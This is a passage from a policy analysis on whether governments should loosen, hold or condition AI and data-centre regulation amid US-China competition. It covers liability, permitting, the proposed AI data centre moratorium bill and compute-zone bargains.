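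A strict government has leverage over companies whose customers are tied to a place, as with driverless taxis and AI prescribing. It has some leverage over chatbot companies, although they can respond by launching late or offering a weaker version. It mostly lacks leverage over data centre construction unless it can withhold advanced chips.

The length of the race is the hardest condition to judge, and governments will act on what they believe about it. A two-year wait for a grid connection matters little to a country whose leaders expect the race to last for decades. If they think it will be over in 18 months, the same wait looks like defeat, and they may waive the rule behind it without first checking whether their rivals have loosened theirs.

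## The case for loosening the rules to stay ahead

Accommodating competition means loosening a rule because rivals might gain if it stayed strict. The Trump administration openly adopted this position in 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off (The Hill, *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit*, 2025). In July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) set out detailed recommendations.

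Supporters argue that China will develop advanced AI whatever the United States does, and that the leader will gain economic and military power. In their view, American rules cause delays that could let China take the lead. If companies respond to the rules by building abroad, the United States also loses much of its ability to supervise them.

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, said that the United States must win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House adds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's technical standards. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argues that the winner's values will spread too. In remarks published in the committee's *We Must Do Both*, he said that AI is coming "whether you like it or not"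 and that the only question is which nation wins.

The case for looser rules still allows for some regulation. The White House wanted federal agencies to test advanced models for national security risks, and it accepted that states could pass "prudent" AI laws. But it also wanted agencies to consider withholding AI funding from states whose rules might make the money less effective.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic asked for

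Before writing the plan, the administration invited public comments. Three leading AI developers replied in March 2025, and all three wanted faster construction. They disagreed much more about regulation.

OpenAI (2025) said that a transmission line can take ten years or more to complete. It proposed a law on the scale of the 1956 act that created the interstate highways, to speed up construction of power lines, fibre-optic cables and gas pipelines. It also wanted "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits, possibly including a national security waiver from federal environmental review. It argued that hundreds of billions of dollars were available for AI projects and would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States moved too slowly.

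OpenAI also asked for relief from state AI laws. It counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year, and argued that such laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Under its proposal, companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership would receive liability protections, including exemption from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. Its example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024.

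In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), Google called a potential lack of new energy the main near-term constraint on AI infrastructure. It cited a projection that AI data centres would need nearly 40 more gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026, and asked for permitting and transmission reform. Like OpenAI, it wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. It also asked that whoever has most control over a step in building or using an AI system be responsible for that step, so developers would not be liable for misuse by their customers.

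Anthropic (2025) made the largest request for electricity. It expected training a single leading model to take about five gigawatts by 2027, and proposed that the country build 50 gigawatts for AI by that year, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. It asked for faster permits and quicker approval of transmission lines. But it also wanted more government oversight, with federal experts testing powerful models and a law requiring developers, including Anthropic, to test for critical national security risks if evidence of such risks emerged. After the plan came out, the company welcomed the faster permits in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* but still called for transparency standards and strict export controls.

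A politician could therefore give all three companies much of what they wanted on construction without changing liability law or overriding any state's AI rules.

### Would restraint give China the lead?

OpenAI argued that China was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Its main evidence was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. OpenAI judged R1 to be about as good at reasoning as several American models. If the lead is that narrow, a delay of a few months could end it.

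But a government can also protect a lead by slowing its rival. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports for this purpose, and the White House promised stronger enforcement of the existing controls. For every month these controls delay China, American regulators could take a month to review a project without shrinking the lead. Supporters of loosening the rules can reply that smugglers get around export controls, so the United States should not let paperwork reduce its lead.

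The two countries might also agree to slow down together. Dean Ball, the main staff writer on the Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that Trump might be the most "dovish" president on China for some time, and more willing than Joe Biden to make a deal. His view is in tension with the claim that China will never wait. But until the two countries have an agreement that each side can check, a country that slows down cannot be sure its rival will too.

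The effect of a modest delay is also unclear. OpenAI told the administration that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, every tenfold increase in resources produces the same gain, so a country that lost a fifth of its compute to slow permits would give up only about a tenth of one such gain. But OpenAI also believes that each equal step in intelligence is worth far more than the last, so even a small gap could matter a great deal. It offers no measurement to support this belief, and the case for urgency depends heavily on it.

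### How much time the rules cost

The White House says environmental permitting and other regulations make it "almost impossible" to build AI infrastructure in the United States at the speed required. It recommended exempting more data centre work from detailed environmental review and opening federal land to developers. It also contrasted China's rapidly growing grid with American energy capacity, which it said had stagnated since the 1970s. The contrast is fair for recent years, but American electricity generation roughly doubled between the mid-1970s and the mid-2000s, under most of the same environmental laws, and then barely grew for more than fifteen years. Weak demand explains much of that slowdown, so it is poor evidence that permits were to blame.

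The rules also protect people. FedScoop's *Energy agenda for Trump AI plan* described the proposals as chipping away at environmental protections and gave the xAI gas turbines in Memphis as an example. Supporters would have to show that a review mostly adds delay and that skipping it would not leave neighbours with more pollution. Their case is plausible for a second study of the same wetland, but much less so for a limit on turbine exhaust.

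Abolishing even a useless permit may not speed up a project, which may be waiting for equipment or workers. OpenAI asked the government to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it give some orders priority, to move data centres up the queue for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear. The White House worried about shortages of electricians and cooling technicians. Suppose a turbine takes four years to arrive and a permit takes two. Abolishing the permit saves no time if the developer can order the turbine first and apply for the permit while it waits, but it saves two years if lenders will not pay for the turbine until the developer has the permit. A government that wants speed should find out which step is causing the delay before it waives any rules.

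In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan objected that the administration was gutting the National Science Foundation while relying on it to carry out much of the plan. Faster permits are a poor substitute for research if the goal is to stay ahead.

### Keeping development within reach

Anthropic makes the argument for looser rules that should appeal most to people worried about safety. It warns that American developers may have to move work overseas if they cannot get enough electricity at home, and says that some authoritarian governments are already courting them with cheap energy. A foreign government could then steal a model, or threaten to shut down the data centre to extract concessions. Developers might also build systems there without proper security. A strict planning rule in Virginia could therefore push the most dangerous work to places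 American inspectors cannot enter.

Home governments keep some control over work abroad. Anthropic proposed requiring countries at high risk of chip smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with American ones and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. An American developer also remains subject to American law wherever its servers are. But an agreement can fail when it is most needed, because the host country's soldiers could reach the data centre before any American official could.

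This argument supports looser rules on construction much better than looser rules on AI itself. Keeping a data centre at home helps with oversight only if the government still oversees what happens inside it. A country that persuaded a developer to stay by promising never to test its models would keep the jobs, the tax revenue and some protection against foreign interference, but little of the safety benefit.

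### When liability keeps a safer machine off the market

The case for loosening liability is that the threat of paying damages can discourage activities that would do more good than harm, a problem called over-deterrence. This argument applies even without a foreign rival.

Suppose doctors in one region write a million prescriptions a year, and 100 of them cause a serious injury, with an average loss of $500,000. The doctors are careful, so under negligence law they owe nothing and the patients bear the losses. An AI system could write the same prescriptions and cause only 40 such injuries, but its maker would be strictly liable and would have to pay for all 40.

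| Per million prescriptions | Doctors | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries | 100 | 40 |
| Cost of writing the prescriptions | $30 million | $18 million |
| Cost of the injuries | $50 million | $20 million |
| Total cost to society | $80 million | $38 million |
| Cost that the provider must cover | $30 million | $38 million |

Clinics will pay at most $30 million for the machine, because doctors can do the same work for that amount. Its maker needs $38 million to break even, so it keeps the machine off the market, and 60 more people are injured every year. The machine would have prevented $30 million of harm, but nobody would have paid the maker for that.

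Applying a negligence rule to the machine would solve the problem if its maker was careful. Capping damages at a little under $300,000 per injury would also solve it, by bringing the maker's costs below $30 million. But a stricter rule for doctors would work too. If clinics had to pay for every injury their doctors caused, using doctors would cost them $80 million and they would buy the machine instead. The problem comes from holding doctors and the machine to different rules, so the example does not by itself show that liability for machines is too strict. The example also assumes that patients cannot tell which service is safer. If they could, many would pay extra for the one that injures fewer people and compensates those it does injure.

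Google's proposal to put liability on whoever controls each step would not help here. If the clinic became liable in place of the maker, it would pay $18 million for the machine and $20 million in damages, still more than the doctors cost. Dividing responsibility more clearly might reduce legal fees and protect developers from lawsuits over harm they could not have prevented, but it would not reduce the total damages.

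Strict liability can also lead to a safer machine. Suppose another $5 million a year of engineering would cut its injuries to 12 a year. Including damages, the machine would then cost $29 million, and the maker could sell it at a small profit. A court applying negligence should also require this extra work, since it prevents $14 million of harm, but only if the injured patients' lawyers could discover that it was possible. But if the safer machine took three years to develop, 180 more people would be injured in the meantime than if the first machine had gone on sale at once. The safer machine would need more than six years in use to make up for those injuries.

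In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led several manufacturers to stop selling it in the United States. In 1986 Congress created a scheme that compensates injured people without making them prove fault, and it later funded the scheme with a tax on each dose. Manufacturers faced fewer lawsuits, and victims could still get compensation. An AI company that asks for protection from lawsuits without proposing a similar way to compensate victims is asking for more than the vaccine makers got.

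The White House recommended a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, had begun under Biden, to make sure that they did not advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also said that the country needed a "try-first" culture, and that health care and other critical sectors were slow to adopt AI, partly because of complicated regulation, distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. But patients who could not sue after an injury might well trust medical AI less, which would slow adoption further.

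Some rules go further than liability and require a person to do the work. Ball told 80,000 Hours that drones and robots could make building site inspections much cheaper if American workplace safety rules did not require a human inspector. He also criticised Nevada and Illinois for barring chatbots from providing mental health services, which he sees as therapists protecting their jobs. He may be right about the motive, but the over-deterrence argument works only if the machine is safer than the person it replaces. Someone would have to show that for therapy chatbots before citing the bans as an example of over-deterrence.

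### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Ball opposes most current proposals to regulate AI, though in the same interview he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%. He worries that governments know too little about what is coming, and that early rules would lock in their mistakes.

One of Ball's examples is continual learning, the ability of an AI system to acquire new skills while in use. Developers might achieve it by giving a model a much larger working memory, in which case regulators could treat it much like today's models. Or they might build a model that constantly rewrites itself as it learns, and a safety test done before release would then be a poor guide to how it behaved a month later. A law written for one design could be useless or harmful for the other. Ball is similarly unsure whether models that anyone can download and modify might prevent a few companies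 from becoming dangerously powerful or turn out to be a terrible idea.

He also expects other interests to capture any powerful AI regulator. Teachers, actors and therapists will want protection from automation, and they could use the powers of an office created to prevent catastrophes. Their lobbying would distract the office from that job. He suggests instead that private inspectors, chartered and audited by the government, examine AI companies much as bank supervisors examine banks. These inspectors may be no harder to capture, since the companies they examined would have even more reason than teachers to influence them.

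Ball supports early government action when a problem is already well defined, as with quantum computers that could break today's encryption, and he thinks much of biosecurity and cybersecurity also qualifies. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because its liability provisions seemed premature, but supported a narrower California law, SB 53, a year later. He changed his mind mainly because o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasoned through problems before answering, convinced him that some serious risks were closer than he had thought.

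His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that a government that waits until the danger is clear may be too late to act. Rules passed early also give officials time to see what works and make changes. Ball's experience supports Wiblin. By his account, o1-preview undermined part of his case against SB 1047, and it appeared within about a month of the bill's final amendments. Legislatures rarely respond that quickly. Ball says that using o1 a little made it apparent how quickly AI would improve, but even people who see this early may have very little time to write rules.

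Ball would answer that good foresight about capabilities is not enough. He is willing to bet his own money on his forecasts, but thinks 60% or 70% confidence is too little to justify imposing a policy on millions of people. That standard is reasonable for a rule that would be a heavy burden if it proved unnecessary. But it is much too demanding for a rule that imposes little burden and guards against a disaster, just as a homeowner does not need to be 60% sure of a fire before buying a smoke alarm.

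### Can a government restore the rules later?

Ball's fear of locking in mistakes suggests a broader argument that it is safer to err towards looser rules. A government that has loosened its rules too far can tighten them again, but an unnecessary rule may survive for decades because nobody gets round to repealing it.

Governments have sometimes restored or created rules quickly. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The deaths led Congress to pass a law the following year requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Relying on governments to correct the rules after people are harmed makes sense for a bad prescribing system that a regulator can withdraw, but it is reckless for any accident that a country might not recover from.

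Protection from liability can be particularly hard to take back. In 1996, when the commercial internet was young, Congress passed Section 230, which shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. When Ball discussed the law nearly thirty years later, it was still in force and some of the world's largest companies depended on it. Construction rules are also hard to restore, because officials can rarely move a data centre that is already running beside a school.

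The promise to restore the rules later also conflicts with the reason for loosening them. If the United States must loosen a safety rule now because China will not wait, the same reason will apply in three years unless China has slowed down or fallen well behind. Supporters need to explain what would allow the rules to return, because otherwise each new Chinese model will be a reason to keep them loose.

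A law can avoid part of this problem by making the relief temporary. The SANDBOX Act, which Cruz proposed in September 2025, comes close to this. It would let AI developers apply to the White House science office for waivers from federal regulations so that they could test products or offer them temporarily (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*). When a waiver runs out, the original rule applies again unless officials renew it. The company has to argue for an extension, and officials can ask how many people its product has injured.

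## The case for holding or tightening the rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes that the speed gained by suspending safety rules, even temporarily, is worth the extra risk, even for a government that cares only about national security. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hold that every month of extra speed adds more to a country's security than early oversight could, so a government should win the race first and restore the rules afterwards. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, but asks whether dropping the rules would make the winner any safer.

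Deregulating to gain a lead in AI makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and a country that gets ahead without safeguards ends up more secure. Abiri thinks none of these is true, though the case for deregulation fails if even one is false.

### Would the lead last?

Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread too fast for any country to stay ahead for long. On one public ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in the thirteen months to February 2025. The cost of matching a given model drops steeply every year, researchers take their know-how with them when they change jobs, and developers publish many of their models for anyone to use.

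How much a rule reduces the leader's advantage depends on how its rival catches up. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January, and a Chinese lab needs six months to copy whatever the Americans release. Without a rule, the Chinese lab has its copy in July. If a three-month safety test postpones the American release until April, the copy arrives in October and the lead is still six months. But if the Chinese lab would have built an equally good model by July without copying, the test cuts the lead to three months. And if spies took the model from the American lab's servers in January, the test delays only the Americans.

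Even a short lead could be valuable. Abiri accepts that a year's lead might justify the sacrifice if a country could use it to do something decisive, such as securing its critical infrastructure. People who expect AI to take over AI research might say that a few months would be enough. The argument therefore depends on what the leader would do with its lead as well as how quickly capabilities spread.

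### How much do rules slow developers?

The second assumption, which Abiri confusingly calls "low drag", is that rules are a heavy drag on developers. His evidence against it is uneven. He cites a programme in which Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision. Authorisation took 40% less time than usual, and firms that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the firms that completed their tests were probably better than average to begin with. The programme is also more like Ted Cruz's proposed waivers than a strict rule.

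The record of the US Food and Drug Administration is more useful. The agency's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a 1992 law let it charge drug makers fees and later reforms created faster routes to approval. An agency with enough money and fixed deadlines can work much faster. Still, a ten-month review could use up a lead as short as the ones Abiri describes.

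He cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, not AI.

Since 2023, China has required a security assessment before companies release AI services to the public. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while officials completed one. Once the paperwork became standard, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks. This is good evidence that Chinese developers do face rules. It also shows that a new rule can cause a serious delay, though much of that delay may disappear once officials and companies have learned the process.

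Abiri relies heavily on the example of environmental regulation. The economist Michael Porter proposed that well-designed pollution rules prompt innovations that can more than repay the cost of complying. Abiri credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate with setting off the electric car boom that produced Tesla. He also cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which reaches the more modest conclusion that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology.

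This evidence applies only partly to AI. Porter's argument works best when pollution is wasted fuel or material, because a factory that cuts its waste saves money. Similarly, a hospital prescribing system that makes fewer errors is more attractive to buyers. But a developer that stops its model from helping to make a biological weapon protects the public and saves almost no money. Regulators can measure exhaust fumes directly, whereas a developer can train a model to do well on a safety test without making it much safer. The benefits may also come slowly. California adopted its mandate in 1990, but Tesla didn't deliver its first car until 2008.

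Abiri concedes that rules can do harm. He says the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most. He concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. This conclusion is a reasonable reading of his evidence, but it is weaker than his claim that the trade-off between safety and speed is largely an illusion.

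### Would the leader be safer?

To test the third assumption, Abiri considers dangers that might arrive at different times. The nearest is deception, such as the fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly pushed down share prices in May 2023. He favours labels that record where a file came from, disclosure of how online platforms promote content, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. A Russian intelligence unit running its own model would ignore an American labelling rule, but duties on platforms could still help because they apply regardless of who made the fake.

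His next example is biological weapons. AI could give small groups expertise that only state laboratories used to have, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. If American developers reach that capability first, an American testing rule would delay the danger and give governments time to prepare, even though it would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing an equally dangerous model later. An American lead therefore makes the rule more useful, contrary to the assumption behind the Regulation Sacrifice.

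A country gains no security by being first to deploy an AI system that it can't control, and Abiri thinks racing makes control less likely. Some supporters of speed argue that democracies must be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at strategically important work, so that it reflects their values. Their argument assumes that democracies could control what they built.

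Abiri's argument is about oversight of AI systems, through testing, disclosure and liability. It hardly bears on planning permission or grid connections.

### Who gains from talk of a race?

Other critics distrust the talk of a race itself. *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* (2023), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, collected examples of such talk being used against antitrust action. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing in 2018 included a prepared answer that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 a trade association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that a set of antitrust bills threatened national security. Former senior defence officials then sent a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large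 technology companies. Meanwhile, China was tightening antitrust enforcement against its own technology giants, Alibaba and Tencent.

Those disputes were about market power and privacy. The AI Now Institute found that by 2025 the argument was also helping AI companies win subsidies and other government support.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called the AI race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives the reasoning. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but almost everyone who promotes the stronger versions of this one is in the West, and many of them stand to gain from investment or looser rules. In practice, the race to AGI is mainly between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise finds that only Washington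 seems to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence.

China does compete in AI, however. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. That could mean competing over chips, factories and exports without racing to build a superintelligence. Such a contest could last for decades, leaving time for safety tests.

A claim that is convenient for companies can still be true. *The three main doctrines* quotes journalists who found that Joe Biden's senior officials brought every private conversation about AI back to China, which suggests that the officials believed what they said in public. Fear of China has also produced rules that the industry dislikes, such as the export controls that closed a large market to the chip company Nvidia. The lobbying record is a good reason to demand evidence when a company says a particular rule helps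 China, but it doesn't show that the rivalry is imaginary.

### Local costs and consent

Many people oppose data centres for reasons that have little to do with China. They object to higher electricity bills, pollution and noise, and to companies deciding what happens to their towns. On 3 November 2026, 40 jurisdictions in ten states voted on data centre restrictions. In preliminary results, voters approved the restrictions almost everywhere, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* (2026). In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters opposed new data centres in their communities.

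Most of the opposition to data centres seems to be to the expansion as a whole, not just to projects nearby. An ABC News poll cited in American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) found that 72% of Americans opposed building data centres in their own communities and 66% opposed building more anywhere in the country. Local opposition can block a project that would benefit a whole region, as Swire warned, but if people objected mainly to having data centres nearby, the gap between those figures would be larger.

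The effect of data centres on household bills is harder to judge than either side suggests. In May 2026, the Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, published a review of more than ten studies by the consulting firm E3. Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026) reports that E3 found no historical evidence that data centres had raised household bills under existing rates. But E3 also attributed to data centres about half of the recent rise in PJM's capacity prices, which are paid to power plants for being available when needed. Households may end up paying part of that increase, so past bills could be a poor guide to future ones.

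Residents can't properly consent to a project if their officials have agreed to keep its details secret. Some developers have obtained such agreements, and a bipartisan bill would restrict them, as Saxena (2026) notes in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat who co-wrote the bill, said that cuts in state and federal funding had left local governments "desperate for revenue". A town that is short of money may accept terms its residents would otherwise refuse.

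### How the moratorium bill would work

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would pause the building of AI data centres nationwide. It is one of the most far-reaching attempts to resist competitive pressure.

The bill covers any site, of any size, that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts if they can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or use liquid cooling. This second test would cover a large site equipped for AI even if its owner claimed to have other plans for it.

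Work on these sites could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop half-finished projects as well as new ones. Operators could keep running existing data centres but not upgrade them. The freeze would last until Congress passed laws ensuring that:

- federal officials review AI products and approve them before release;
- workers share in the economic gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing jobs and to share AI companies' wealth with the public;
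- any data centre built or upgraded afterwards creates union jobs, takes no subsidies, does not raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, and needs the approval of the communities it affects.

One of these laws would also have to state that the moratorium was over.

AI companies that dislike regulation now benefit when Congress does nothing. Under the bill, inaction would stop them from building, so they would have a strong reason to help Congress agree on rules. But the conditions for ending the freeze are very broad. No law can guarantee that AI will displace no jobs, and Congress has argued for decades about how to share wealth. In practice, the freeze would end when a majority decided that Congress had done enough, or when a later Congress repealed it.

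### The ban on exporting AI hardware

A freeze in one country gives developers a reason to build in another. The bill would address this by banning exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage systems for use in AI data centres, or in training or running AI models at scale. The ban would apply to every country without laws comparable to those needed to end the American freeze. It would also cover shipments between foreign countries, which matters because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

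The ban is meant to remove the reward that led Northland and Southland to loosen their rules. A country with loose rules could not equip its new data centres with American hardware unless it adopted similar laws.

This could work quite well against a small haven such as the United Arab Emirates, which cannot make advanced chips. It would work much less well against China, which has its own chip industry. Abiri himself argues that existing export controls have had limited success there. Resisters can't easily claim both that controls hardly slow China and that a wider ban would make it comply. The bill also would not stop an American company from renting existing data centres abroad.

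The ban's breadth is also a problem. Probably no country has laws covering the whole list, so at first the ban would hit close allies as well as rivals. American chip companies would lose most of their foreign AI customers just as the freeze stopped new construction at home, and foreign chipmakers would have a large market to themselves. The United States would also need some of those allies to help enforce the ban. Allies could more easily match a shorter list, perhaps only safety review before release and protection against theft.

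### Would a freeze help China?

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called a moratorium on data centres a "surrender flag" to China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed and refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). The Data Center Coalition said a freeze would lead to the loss of hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and billions of dollars in local tax revenue.

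The bill's findings lend the objection some support. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as open to slowing down. But Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too, and Amodei also made his support depend on other countries. The freeze would begin the day the bill became law, whether or not other countries or companies had paused.

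Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez answer partly with the export ban and partly by rejecting how the contest is framed. In his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders says the country can't let "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that will reshape its economy and democracy. Abiri's work suggests a further reply, that more American compute without oversight would also put Americans at risk.

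How much a freeze would help China depends mostly on how long it lasted. Abiri cites an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. If China doubled its own every year while America's stood still, it would catch up in a little over three years. A six-month freeze would leave most of the gap in place, but one that lasted until Congress had resolved questions about the future of work might not. The objection is much weaker against narrower forms of resistance, such as keeping a pollution limit or refusing to exempt developers from lawsuits.

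### The bill in December 2026

Sanders introduced the Senate bill on 25 March 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine Democratic co-sponsors. The proposal still had little support in Congress at the start of July, as Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*. Later that month, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee with main responsibility for the bill, threatened a national moratorium if his party won the House, according to Siegel (2026) in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*.

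Democrats won both chambers in November. On 17 November, a group of current and incoming House members called for the bill to pass, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who still chaired Pallone's committee, remained firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino, *Daily on Energy*, 2026).

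Neither chamber had voted on the bill by early December. It will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, but they would normally need 60 votes to end debate on the bill and 67 to override a veto by President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres. Some Democrats would rather set terms for construction than stop it. Landsman plans a single large bill that would make developers pay for the electricity and grid upgrades they need and disclose how much water they use.

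## The case for trading faster approval for conditions

Landsman's plan would let construction continue under certain conditions. Supporters of such bargains argue that developers value speed, so a government should grant it only in exchange for commitments. A company waiting for a permit or a grid connection may agree to build its own power plant, or to protect its models from theft, in return for a quick decision. A company that fears lawsuits may agree to buy insurance or submit to testing if the law limits its liability.

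Figures in *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the Washington think tank IFP, suggest that developers with chips on order should accept quite expensive conditions if these let them start a few months sooner. A data centre built around Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $45,000 per chip. Over a four-year life that is $11,250 a year, compared with about $550 a year for electricity. A condition that doubled the price of power would cost the owner an extra $2,200 per chip over the four years, about as much as leaving the chip idle for ten weeks.

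### Federal land with strings attached

President Biden tried this kind of bargain six days before he left office. His order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each on their own land to lease to developers for data centres that could train the most advanced models.

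A developer would have got a site and a fast decision. Federal agencies were to aim to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025, assign staff to the environmental reviews and look for spare grid capacity nearby. In return, the developer would have had to:

- obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's consumption hour by hour;
- pay all the costs, including environmental reviews, new transmission lines, eventual demolition and a market rent;
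- follow government security standards, including for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
- sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help evaluate models for national security risks.

The two departments would have enforced these terms as landlords, and the order also called for security regulations backed by penalties. The testing condition required developers to cooperate with evaluations, but the lease terms did not let the institute stop a model that did badly.

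President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before any developer had signed a lease under it. His replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers federal land, quicker reviews and possible loans, grants and tax incentives. Projects can qualify by committing $500 million or adding more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. The new order does not require clean power, model testing or high labour standards.

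The Energy Department kept the financial conditions. When it invited bids for four sites later that year, developers still had to pay for building, running and dismantling their projects, arrange their own grid connections and include new power generation, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. In July 2026 the department chose the investment firm Brookfield to build a $100 billion data centre at Paducah, Kentucky, where the government used to enrich uranium. The energy company NextEra would supply it with up to 2 gigawatts of gas power and 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* notes that the department had invited bids that used small nuclear reactors but did not require them. Under Biden's terms, the gas plant would have counted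 as clean only if it captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide.

Kentucky's utility regulator must also approve the agreement to supply the site with power. Even with federal land and backing, the department does not expect construction to finish until 2031, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026).

### Special compute zones

IFP proposed a different bargain from Biden's, with zones for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest at the time. Developers would get federal loans, faster permits and priority for scarce equipment such as gas turbines. In return, they would have to meet named standards for protecting their models, including the strictest cybersecurity certification that the Defense Department requires of its contractors. They could use gas, because IFP thought Biden's insistence on clean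 power put American sites at a disadvantage.

The case for tying energy to security rests on competition between developers. A company that spends heavily on stopping Chinese state hackers may fall behind one that does not, even though the whole country suffers if a powerful model is stolen. Making fast power conditional on good security would remove that disadvantage. Federal lenders would enforce the conditions, and IFP points to the CHIPS Act of 2022, which lets the Commerce Department take back subsidies from chipmakers that break their security commitments. But IFP admits that the standards it lists would not stop the most sophisticated attackers, so intelligence agencies would also have to help design and test the sites.

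Under IFP's plan, the government could use emergency economic powers to waive environmental reviews and perhaps override local zoning. The whole country would benefit from better security, but people living near the zone would lose their say over noise and pollution. In *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”*, the AI Now Institute objects that such zones generally lack accountability to the community and that the benefits rarely reach residents.

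*Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, deals with this problem better. The think tank notes that permits for a European data centre often take more than 48 months. In its zones they would take at most 180 days, and a developer could start building if the authorities had not objected by then. Officials would choose former industrial sites and carry out broad environmental assessments before any developer applied. Some of the time saved would therefore come from doing the review earlier, without lowering the standard.

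In return, developers would gradually move to round-the-clock carbon-free power and publish their water use and hourly emissions. Security requirements would depend on the work. A data centre running ordinary commercial software would need only standard protection, while one handling defence work would need special hardware and staff vetted by intelligence agencies. The think tank wants an EU regulation to make these terms binding in every member state.

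### A pledge to protect household bills

On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI made a pledge about their data centres, with no stated concession in return. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), they agreed to obtain new power for the centres, pay for the necessary grid upgrades and keep paying for the capacity even if they did not use it. They also promised to invest in local communities and help keep the grid reliable.

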